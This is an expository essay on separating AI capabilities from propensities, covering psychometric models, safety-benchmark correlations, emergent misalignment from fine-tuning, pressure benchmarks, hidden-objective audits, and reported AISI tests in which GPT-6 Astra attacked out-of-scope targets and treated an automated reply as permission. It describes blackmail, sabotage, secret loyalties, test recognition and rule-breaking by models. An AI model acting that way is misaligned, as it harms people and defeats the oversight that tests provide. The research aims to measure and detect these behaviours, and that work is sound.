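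William Fleeson (2001) offers another way to reconcile stable character with changeable behaviour. He asked people to report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they had acted during the previous hour. The same person was often talkative at one time and withdrawn at another, and most people showed a wide range on every trait. But each person's average for one half of the period was very close to their average for the other half. Fleeson proposes that a trait is a distribution of behaviour, with a centre and a spread. On this view, an extravert acts in an outgoing way more often than most people do, but is still quiet at times.

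On this view, one lie doesn't refute the claim that someone is honest, and one truthful answer barely supports it. An examiner has to estimate how often the person lies, and preferably in which circumstances. Fleeson's method suits traits that people display every hour. It is harder to apply to embezzlement, because most people rarely have a chance to embezzle and an embezzler would be unlikely to report it.

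### Carrying the findings over to machines

These studies show that how well people perform on a test is a moderate guide to how well they ordinarily perform, and a poor guide to their self-control or kindness. Direct tests of honesty work best when they resemble the situation of interest or cover many different situations. Applying the same numbers to AI systems would require several assumptions that we have little reason to make.

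A correlation describes differences within a particular group, and the .42 comes from workers who differed in ability, interests and reasons for working. To get a comparable figure for language models, a researcher would need to measure both kinds of performance in a large sample of models. Many models learn from similar text by similar methods, and a developer may train a new model to be both more capable and more cautious than the last. The correlation could be higher or lower than the human one, or negative, and it could change when developers changed their methods.

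We would also have to assume that maximum and typical performance differ for the same reasons in models as in people. The students looking up prices got bored, but a model may do worse in ordinary use because its user wrote a vague request or paid for less computing, neither of which has much to do with motivation as psychologists understand it. If so, a gap between its best and its usual results wouldn't be evidence that it was unwilling to try.

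The findings about consistency need even more caution when applied to models. The children's tests correlated weakly, at .23, and may have correlated at all because each child had the same parents and the same fear of disgrace in every situation. A model's training might make its conduct more uniform than a child's, or might teach it separate habits for conversation and for work with tools, and the children's results can't show which.

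Epstein's point about averages is easier to apply to AI models, because the formula makes no assumptions about psychology. It requires only that occasions correlate with each other to about the same degree. An evaluator can also run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, while Hartshorne and May probably could not have repeated a test that often without the child noticing. But 1,000 runs of one scenario would measure precisely how often a coding assistant misuses one kind of flaw. The evaluator would still need other scenarios to find out what the assistant does when it comes across a colleague's password.

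## Measuring tendencies in language models

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than Hartshorne and May could ask a child. Some have adapted the statistics of ability testing to measure propensities, and others have compared many models to see whether those with higher capability scores also score higher on safety.

### The usual curve for ability

In the standard logistic model of item response theory, the method from educational testing, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

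*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The slope, *a*, sets how sharply the question separates more able test-takers from less able ones. If the slope is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone two units more able has a chance of about 88%, and someone two units less able about 12%.

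More ability always helps on this curve, so the curve doesn't suit a propensity such as caution, which can be too strong or too weak.

### A curve with two sides

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes a "bilogistic" model for such cases. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is correct if the aim is to make the most money on average. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500. The researchers put the range for success between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion where positive numbers mean caution.

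Their formula multiplies a curve that rises at the lower limit, *l*, by one that falls at the upper limit, *u*:

*P* = σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)) / σ(*a*′*r*)²

Here θ is the model's propensity, *r* is half the width of the band, and *a*′ = *a* + e<sup>1/*r*</sup> − 1 is an adjusted slope. The adjustments make success certain in the middle of the band and keep it close to 50% at its limits.

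For the question about money, *r* is 2. With a slope of 1, *a*′ is about 1.65 and the divisor is about 0.93.

- At θ = −1, the middle of the band, both curves give 0.964, and 0.964 × 0.964 / 0.93 is 1.00.
- At θ = 1, the upper limit, the rising curve gives 0.999 and the falling one 0.5, so the chance of success is 0.54.
- At θ = 2, the falling curve gives only 0.16, and the chance of success is 0.17.

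A model at −4 also has a 0.17 chance of success, but because it is too reckless. Oddly, under this formula a model with no bias, at 0, succeeds only 90% of the time, while one that slightly prefers risk always succeeds. This happens because the formula puts the peak in the middle of the band, wherever that is, and not because anything about the question makes preferring risk an advantage.

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve stays at 1 and the formula becomes the usual one for ability. The same mathematics therefore covers both capabilities and propensities, with capability as the case where a system can't have too much of the trait.

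A band also gives information that a single number would lose. Some questions require strict neutrality, so even a slight preference for red or blue leads to the wrong answer. For others, a preference for either colour makes no difference. Both bands are centred on 0, but the first is very narrow and the second is unlimited.

To estimate a model's propensity, the researchers give it many questions with different bands and find the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most probable.

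### Twelve models under instruction

The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, preferring certainty to risk, preferring company to working alone, and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about, which they call ultracrepidarianism. They used AI tools to generate multiple-choice questions with three options each. There were about 250 questions for each propensity according to the main text, but 1,412 altogether, or about 350 each, according to an appendix. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, estimated the band for every question using a written rubric.

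The questions were meant to be easy, so that a wrong answer would reveal a bias rather than a lack of ability. In one, a model chooses between a red car that gets 19.2 miles to the gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. Only an extreme preference for red or blue should stop a model from choosing the yellow car.

Twelve models answered the questions under seven system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, and also without one. The prompts ranged from an absolute preference for safer options, through neutrality, to an absolute preference for riskier ones. One of the cautious prompts instructed the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one was massively better, for instance worth more than twice as much on average.

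Most models followed the instructions in their prompts. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the level set in the prompt correlated at 0.9 or more with the level estimated from the answers. Introversion was harder to induce, and only four of the twelve models reached that correlation for it. The correlation for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models was just 0.12.

Without a system prompt, most estimates were fairly close to neutral. The main exception was Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, whose risk-aversion estimate was −2.79, near the risk-seeking end of the scale. But its estimate was −0.27 when a prompt told it to have an absolute preference for risk, and 1.33 when a prompt told it to have no preference. An instruction to seek risk is unlikely to have made the model more cautious. Perhaps any system prompt changes how it answers, or perhaps it was getting questions wrong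 for reasons largely unrelated to risk. Either way, −2.79 is a poor basis for predicting how it would manage someone's savings.

### Whether propensities improve predictions

The researchers then tried to predict which questions a model would get right. They used 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. A model that tends to answer when it doesn't know should do badly on those, while an overly timid one should do badly on the rest. They prompted each model to be timid, neutral or overconfident.

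They had ratings for each question on 18 capabilities it demanded, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. They trained one set of classifiers on these ratings alone, and another on the ratings plus bands for one or all four of the propensities.

They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, so a gain of 0.02 means the classifier ranks about two more such pairs in every 100 correctly.

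Adding the propensities usually improved predictions, by 0.02 or 0.03 according to the study's summary and by 0.003 to 0.020 according to its averages. Individual results varied widely. For an overconfident version of Google's Gemma 3, AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.864, but for a timid version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it fell from 0.629 to 0.586 when the classifier used all four propensities. Replacing each band with its midpoint made predictions worse by 0.009 to 0.017 on average, which supports using bands.

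A harder test used six existing benchmarks that weren't designed to measure propensities, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, American admissions tests for college and law school. When the classifiers had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding the propensities improved AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38). When they were tested on a benchmark they hadn't trained on, the gain was 0.019 (*p* = 0.0068), and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. A result this strong would occur less than once in 100 trials if the propensities made no difference, but models from the same family are probably too similar to count as separate evidence.

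The gain is most useful in the second case, since evaluators usually want to know about situations they haven't tested. A classifier that has already seen a benchmark may learn its peculiarities from the capability ratings, and so need the rest less.

### What the experiment measured

The experiment is good evidence that instructions can move a model along these scales and that researchers can detect the movement. It is much weaker evidence about the model's own propensities, because the prompts supplied most of the variation. If a model chooses the safer option after being told to, the result partly measures how well it follows instructions, which is a capability. This is still useful to a company that gives its coding assistant a system prompt, since the company needs to know how far the prompt will change the assistant's behaviour.

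The improved predictions are also limited as evidence, because the classifiers used ratings of the questions, not the propensity scores that models received on the earlier test. The classifiers learned that a model tends to fail on questions that call for a certain kind of restraint, but nobody checked whether its score for restraint on one test predicted its behaviour on the other.

Three of the four propensities are also far from being ends. We can learn nothing about what a model is trying to achieve from a preference for red, and very little from a preference for company or certainty. Ultracrepidarianism is closer to the traits that matter for trust, because a model that answers confidently without knowing can mislead people. Even here, the researchers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. A coding assistant that uses a colleague's password without permission may complete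 its task perfectly, and a classifier trained to predict success would classify that as a success.

We could extend the method to cases like this by changing what counts as success. An evaluator measuring how readily the assistant reports flaws could give a serious flaw in a login page a wide band, since almost any assistant ought to report it. A harmless oddity would have a band that stopped low on the scale, because only an overanxious assistant would report it. But someone would have to decide where each band ended, and customers might disagree about how many warnings they want. The evaluator would also need to vary incentives, as Voudouris and colleagues propose, because an assistant answering a written question about a flaw has nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

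### Twenty-eight propensities

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 covers traits much closer to ends. They sort its 28 propensities into five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Survival includes risk aversion, and influence includes altruism, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism. Two propensities concern power: the need for power, which is a tendency to seek personal impact or control, and power as a value, which is a tendency to treat status and control as desirable ends. Psychologists distinguish the two in people, but Romero and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that the distinction holds for artificial agents.

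The questions use settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. In one example from the cooperativeness rubric, a virus is spreading through a computer network. A server can coordinate its defences with other servers, or refuse because it prefers to work alone, in which case the virus destroys it and the company goes bankrupt. Only a very uncooperative system should refuse. Like the babysitter question, though, this one makes the sensible choice obvious, and a model could choose it without being inclined to cooperate when the benefits were less clear.

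Each question in the battery separates two neighbouring levels, and its intended band runs from the boundary between them to one end of the scale. Some questions can therefore detect too little cooperation and others too much, so finding where a model lies on the scale requires both kinds.

The two language models that labelled the questions agreed much more on some traits than others. Their bands matched exactly on 62% of the questions about cooperativeness, but on only 6% of those about psychopathy. They also disagreed more than usual on benevolence and universalism, two values that involve concern for other people. On universalism, both ends of their bands were within one level of each other for only 54% of the questions. These are some of the traits we would most like to measure, so the disagreement is a reason for caution.

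The battery mainly contributes a common set of scales, which should make studies easier to compare. Its questions could still predict very little. Romero and colleagues say that researchers will have to judge the rubrics by how well they explain and predict what systems do. Their paper leaves propensities in agents to future work.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that a model's capability score was often a strong predictor of its safety score. That shouldn't be the case if capability and propensity are as separate as these methods assume.

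They first combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one score. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models. For 26 models trained for conversation, it captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

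**Correlation between capability and safety scores, from Ren and colleagues**

| Benchmark | What earns a higher safety score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | .79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety training | −.31 |
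| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | −.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of about .68. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore more closely related to general capability than many capability tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. Their title refers to the danger that a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

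In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 newer models, released in 2024 and 2025, and found a similar mixture. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at .71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

The relationship was different in fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models avoided doing so less often, with a correlation of −.44 across 21 models, but the correlation shrank to −.16 when Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to 40. The correlation between two of their safety tests had changed even more, from −.64 among seven models to .02 among 18. With so few models, adding or removing a handful can make a trend appear or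 vanish.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents, found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how safely they tend to act. Its measure of safe propensities correlated at about .10 with ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest propensities towards unsafe conduct, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a high rating and a much weaker propensity.

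### Whether capability predicts conduct

The high correlations could mean that more capable models behave better, or that the benchmarks measure capability. The second explanation seems right for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and R-Judge. A model does well on ETHICS by recognising what most people would consider wrong, which takes knowledge and reading comprehension. The research on ethics professors suggests that being better at this doesn't necessarily make anyone behave better. Ren and colleagues also distinguish moral knowledge from propensities, but they warn against relying on that distinction to judge a particular benchmark without measuring its correlation with capabilities.

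The scoring can also reward something other than safety or capability. On R-Judge, a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690 on the official measure. That is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

A model that lacks ability can also appear well behaved. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the safety score doesn't separate an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.89, and was one of the weakest models at answering difficult science questions. It may have refused more often than the others, but it may also have been worse at carrying out harmful plans. To measure its propensities, an evaluator would have to count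 how often it attempted the tasks, including the attempts that failed.

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure similar conduct, not just because both reflect what a model knows. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, scores on AgentHarm still correlated at .72 with how well models resisted jailbreaks in a separate test, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from .17 to .97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the result resembles the finding that children who copied from an answer key once tended to do so again.

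Capability scores can help predict a propensity such as sycophancy. In the 2024 study, the correlation of −.67 means that the more capable of two models was also the more sycophantic about 74 times in 100. But this relationship depended on how developers were training models at the time. If they began to penalise flattery, the correlation could weaken or reverse without any change in what the models were able to do.

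Differences between developers could produce a correlation in the other direction. A rich company can afford both a large model and extensive safety training, so its models may be more capable and better behaved even if capability has no effect on behaviour. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests in several languages, the correlation depended on what researchers compared. Ten models took a knowledge test in ten languages, and across the 100 combinations of model and language, better knowledge went with fewer successful attacks on the model's safety training, at a correlation of −.47. After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation was only −.03. So a model that knew more in one language than those averages would predict wasn't unusually hard to attack in that language. This doesn't settle whether more capable models are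 safer overall, because the adjustment removed the average differences between models.

Comparing versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. In the experiment with graded prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an estimated risk aversion of −2.16 under the most reckless instructions and 2.37 under the most cautious, with no retraining in between. Someone who knew only how capable GPT-4o was could not have known which of these attitudes to risk it would show.

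## Experiments that compare what models can do with what they choose

The prompts that changed GPT-4o's attitude to risk specified the attitude it should have. Researchers have also changed models' behaviour without describing the new behaviour to them, by training them on examples of something else. They can then check whether the models' abilities changed too.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Afterwards, some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and others advocated eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers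 call this effect emergent misalignment.

The original study included two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational group had much the same practice in writing flawed code, so practice alone can't explain why the models trained on insecure code without such a request changed. One explanation is that the examples imply different things about the assistant, since slipping a flaw into a stranger's program is a kind of betrayal and giving a teacher the flawed example she asked for is not.

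The effect is less common than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues' best-known figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tried, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs.

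Training on bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and personal finance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while none of the matching sets of correct answers did. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before training on wrong advice and more than 40% of the time afterwards.

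GPT-4o dates from 2024, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code also made the much newer Qwen3.5 less aligned.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's behavior without retraining it. They compared the model's internal activity before and after it was trained on bad advice, and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made them less misaligned. Because the original model had learned nothing new, it must already have been able to give such answers.

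### Whether the models' abilities changed

If fine-tuning also damaged the models, some of their bad answers could be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each of eight open models separately on each of 13 sets of bad examples. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, abuse and dangerous advice, on questions about subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. They also tested each model's ability to answer science questions, solve arithmetic problems and follow instructions.

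They express a change in behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards, its deception rate has risen by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points, so Δ is 0.4. The table gives averages over all sets of training examples.

**Changes after fine-tuning on bad examples, from Domingues and colleagues**

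| Model | Misaligned behaviour (Δ) | Capability score, in points | Share of coherent answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

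Capability scores changed by less than two points in six of the eight models. Someone who saw only those scores would not have known that Llama's behaviour had become much worse while Qwen3.8's had hardly changed.

But the training also made six of these models much less likely to give a coherent answer. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers when they measured misalignment, which avoids counting nonsense as malice but leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Some of the behaviours they measured are also hard to distinguish from ignorance, since a model may state a falsehood because it no longer knows the truth. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for abuse or hostility to humans, and Llama got worse on both by about 0.3.

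Ministral is the least clear case because it had both the largest change in behaviour and the largest loss of ability. But the loss of ability can't explain all of the change in behaviour, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and its behaviour changed less than half as much.

Qwen3.8, one of the newest models, may be less robust than it looks. The fine-tuning method changed only some parts of a network and left much of Qwen3.8's unusual design untouched, so other training might have changed its behaviour more.

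The controls suggest that the content of the examples mattered. For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same requests with good answers, and those copies hardly changed. But each result comes from a single training run, and language models did the scoring, so small differences between models mean little.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model while training it on insecure code, and tested how well each copy had learned the task and how it behaved otherwise. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had made 93% of its progress on the coding task after eight of 40 steps, but was still no more misaligned, by their test, than a copy trained on secure code. By the end of training it was much more misaligned. Over the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the models had made an average of 93% of their progress on the task when the last copy that still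 behaved well was saved.

A customer who tested the copies from step 8 and step 40 only on coding would find little difference between them. But the training may not have taught mainly a skill. A model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.1 could presumably write insecure code on request from the start, and training made it do so without being asked. If so, the experiment shows the model developing one bad tendency and then a much broader one, while its underlying ability may have changed very little.

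Ability may still affect how far a bad tendency spreads. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of .67 between a model's size and how misaligned it became. The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. Perhaps larger models are more likely to apply what they learn from code to other subjects, an ability that usually makes them more useful.

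### When standard questions miss the change

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples used in the educational control and found significant misalignment when a question included cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational. So the training had left a bad tendency that the original questions didn't bring out. Models trained on unrequested flaws still differed in that they misbehaved without any such cue.

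Mixing bad training examples with plenty of good ones does not reliably prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when it was instructed to format its answers as pieces of Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same formatting instructions, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

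In another experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it did as well as the original GPT-4o. Someone who looked only at that score and the model's answers to the standard questions would have seen no sign of a problem.

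Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, but they measured this with general questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and found that a model could still misbehave when a prompt looked like programming. The good examples may have masked the tendency more than they removed it.

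### Adding pressure

An experimenter can change a model's reasons to misbehave instead of changing the model itself. *PropensityBench* gives an agent a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explain what each tool does and that either will achieve the goal, and they warn the agent not to use the harmful one. Using either tool takes no special knowledge, so the choice is supposed to reflect the agent's propensity rather than its skill. For example, an agent that couldn't break into a computer on its own can still choose a simulated tool for doing so.

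The benchmark has 979 scenarios in computer security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself). The researchers run each scenario under six kinds of pressure, including shortage of time or money and threats to the agent's own survival, and increase the pressure in stages. Agents rarely chose the harmful tool without pressure, but chose it much more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 79.0%. All the models in the study date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

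One comparison changed only the name of the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the name made the harm obvious and 59.3% when it sounded innocent, although the tool did the same thing and came with the same warning in both cases. The model's ability to use the tool can't explain the difference. Some of its apparent caution seems to have been a reaction to alarming words. The researchers also found a large gap between what models said about safety policies and what they did, as the work on ethics professors might lead us to expect.

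Such scenarios are contrived. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool is nominally equivalent to the unsafe one, but it never works. Every valid attempt to use it returns an error message citing a fault in the system behind the tool. The agent has to break a rule or fail, while messages about deadlines accumulate. Lynch and colleagues' 2025 blackmail tests also gave the agents an unusually strong reason to misbehave and an obvious way to do it, so the blackmail rate of up to 96% is a poor guide to how often those models would blackmail the people they work for.

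The researchers reply that most people also avoid doing harm until they are under stress or have a strong incentive, so a calm test would miss the tendency. This is a good reason to include pressure, even if the scenarios aren't typical. The comparison within a scenario can be informative even if the overall rate isn't. If an agent uses the safe tool when it has plenty of time and the harmful one when it doesn't, time pressure affects its choice, which matters to a company whose agents will face tight deadlines. Agents have also misbehaved outside invented scenarios. Scientific American reports that some took unsanctioned actions against real people during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

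The reply is weaker if the agent acts differently because the scenario seems artificial. An agent given one failing tool, one forbidden tool and a series of urgent messages might reasonably conclude that someone is testing it, or that the story requires it to use the forbidden tool.

### Hiding an aim and looking for it

Nobody knows for certain what ends most models have. Researchers can get around this by giving a model a secret aim and asking an auditor to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to have a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for the same purpose in *AuditBench*.

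The researchers started with Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, and trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were habits, such as flattery or making up references. Others were more like ends, including a secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They taught half the models by example and half with invented documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit it. An auditor therefore couldn't rely on asking a model about its behaviour, because it could act on a secret loyalty while denying it.

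The auditor was another AI system, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model it was investigating and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any of the guesses was right.

With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with tools that used a third model to produce many different prompts:

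- In 58.0% of audits, it succeeded with a tool that gave the model plain text to continue, outside the usual format of a conversation.
- In 53.2%, it succeeded with one that made the model write what a user might say next. Marks and colleagues had introduced this technique, which may reveal things a model has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.
- In 51.6%, it succeeded with one that supplied the first words of the model's answer.

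Without the third model to produce the prompts, these techniques were no better than conversation. Looking inside the network helped with some models but was less useful overall than varied prompting. One method meant to make the models more honest reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%.

Ordinary capability tests would probably have missed most of these aims. A model with a secret loyalty could solve equations as well as one without. For the models taught by demonstration, half the training examples were ordinary conversations, included to keep them behaving normally most of the time. But a test that checked references might catch the model that invented them, although it wouldn't show whether the model was careless or had learned to invent them.

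Tests of conduct can also fail to reveal an aim if they cover the wrong situations. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts from Petri, an automated system that puts models through conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour. The auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so few of them would reveal a concern for animals.

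The auditor's success rates probably make real audits look easier than they are. The auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know whether it had a hidden aim, and would need to avoid reporting one in a model that had none. Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor found more than 80% of the behaviours learned from documents, but the tool helped much less with those learned from examples. Nobody knows which of these an aim that arose by accident would be more like.

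### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In a comparison published in September 2026, AISI gave newer models a security exercise on simulated systems and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the permitted scope, which nobody had asked them to do. It switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous computer activity. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that that model took fewer tests.

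Astra's higher rate of completed attacks could come from greater ability, a stronger inclination to attack, or both. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 36.5% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 80% of its attempts and Sol in about 17%. Their rates of completed attacks would then be 29.2% and roughly 6.3%. The rates would be the same if each model succeeded in 80% of its attempts, but Astra attempted an attack in 36.5% of runs and Sol in about 8%.

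There is good evidence that Astra is more able than Sol. AISI also tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, where breaking in was the assigned task. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that weren't cut short and that Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the two models' results on the same test differed greatly. If the unrequested attacks were nearly as hard, Sol may have tried and failed more often than its 6.3% suggests.

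Ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AISI says that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity, which includes more than completed attacks, more often than the earlier models did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. A lack of understanding can't explain every case either. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had expressly forbidden it.

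Other evidence makes Astra look more cautious. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A careful employee would have asked again or left the target alone.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one of the company's simulations, reviewers flagged 34 of Astra's actions as fairly serious across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 of Sol's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives these figures and adds that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

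The two sets of results can both be right, because a model could break rules less often in most work and more often in a security exercise, just as the imaginary system B behaved well until it had a strong incentive. Astra's greater ability might even contribute to its rule-breaking in the exercise, if it finds ways to reach its goal that Sol misses. Most likely, Astra was both more able to complete these attacks and, in this setting, more inclined to attempt them. To estimate how much each contributed, we would need to know how many attacks each model began, and how often each succeeded when AISI told it to attack the same targets.

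### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves under test roughly as it would elsewhere. That assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may then follow rules more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nobody can be harmed in a simulation. AISI considered evaluation awareness the main limitation of its results on Astra.

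Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the sessions it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 19.6% of test sessions. If it recognises 90%, she will observe misbehaviour in only 2%, although the model is just as likely to misbehave in real use. A lower rate of observed misbehaviour in a new version could therefore mean that it behaves better or that it recognises more tests.

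Training can unintentionally increase evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported an experimental training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. That model is now old, and other training may have a different effect. Researchers usually detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they can miss cases in which it recognises the test without writing this down.

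More recent evaluations have the same problem. In April 2026, AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and named evaluation awareness as an important limitation. According to the summary of a related AISI study, reposted on Daily AI News, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Preview was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention unprompted that it was under evaluation, but both could tell a test from real use when asked. So even evaluation awareness involves both a capability to recognize tests and a propensity to mention them unprompted.

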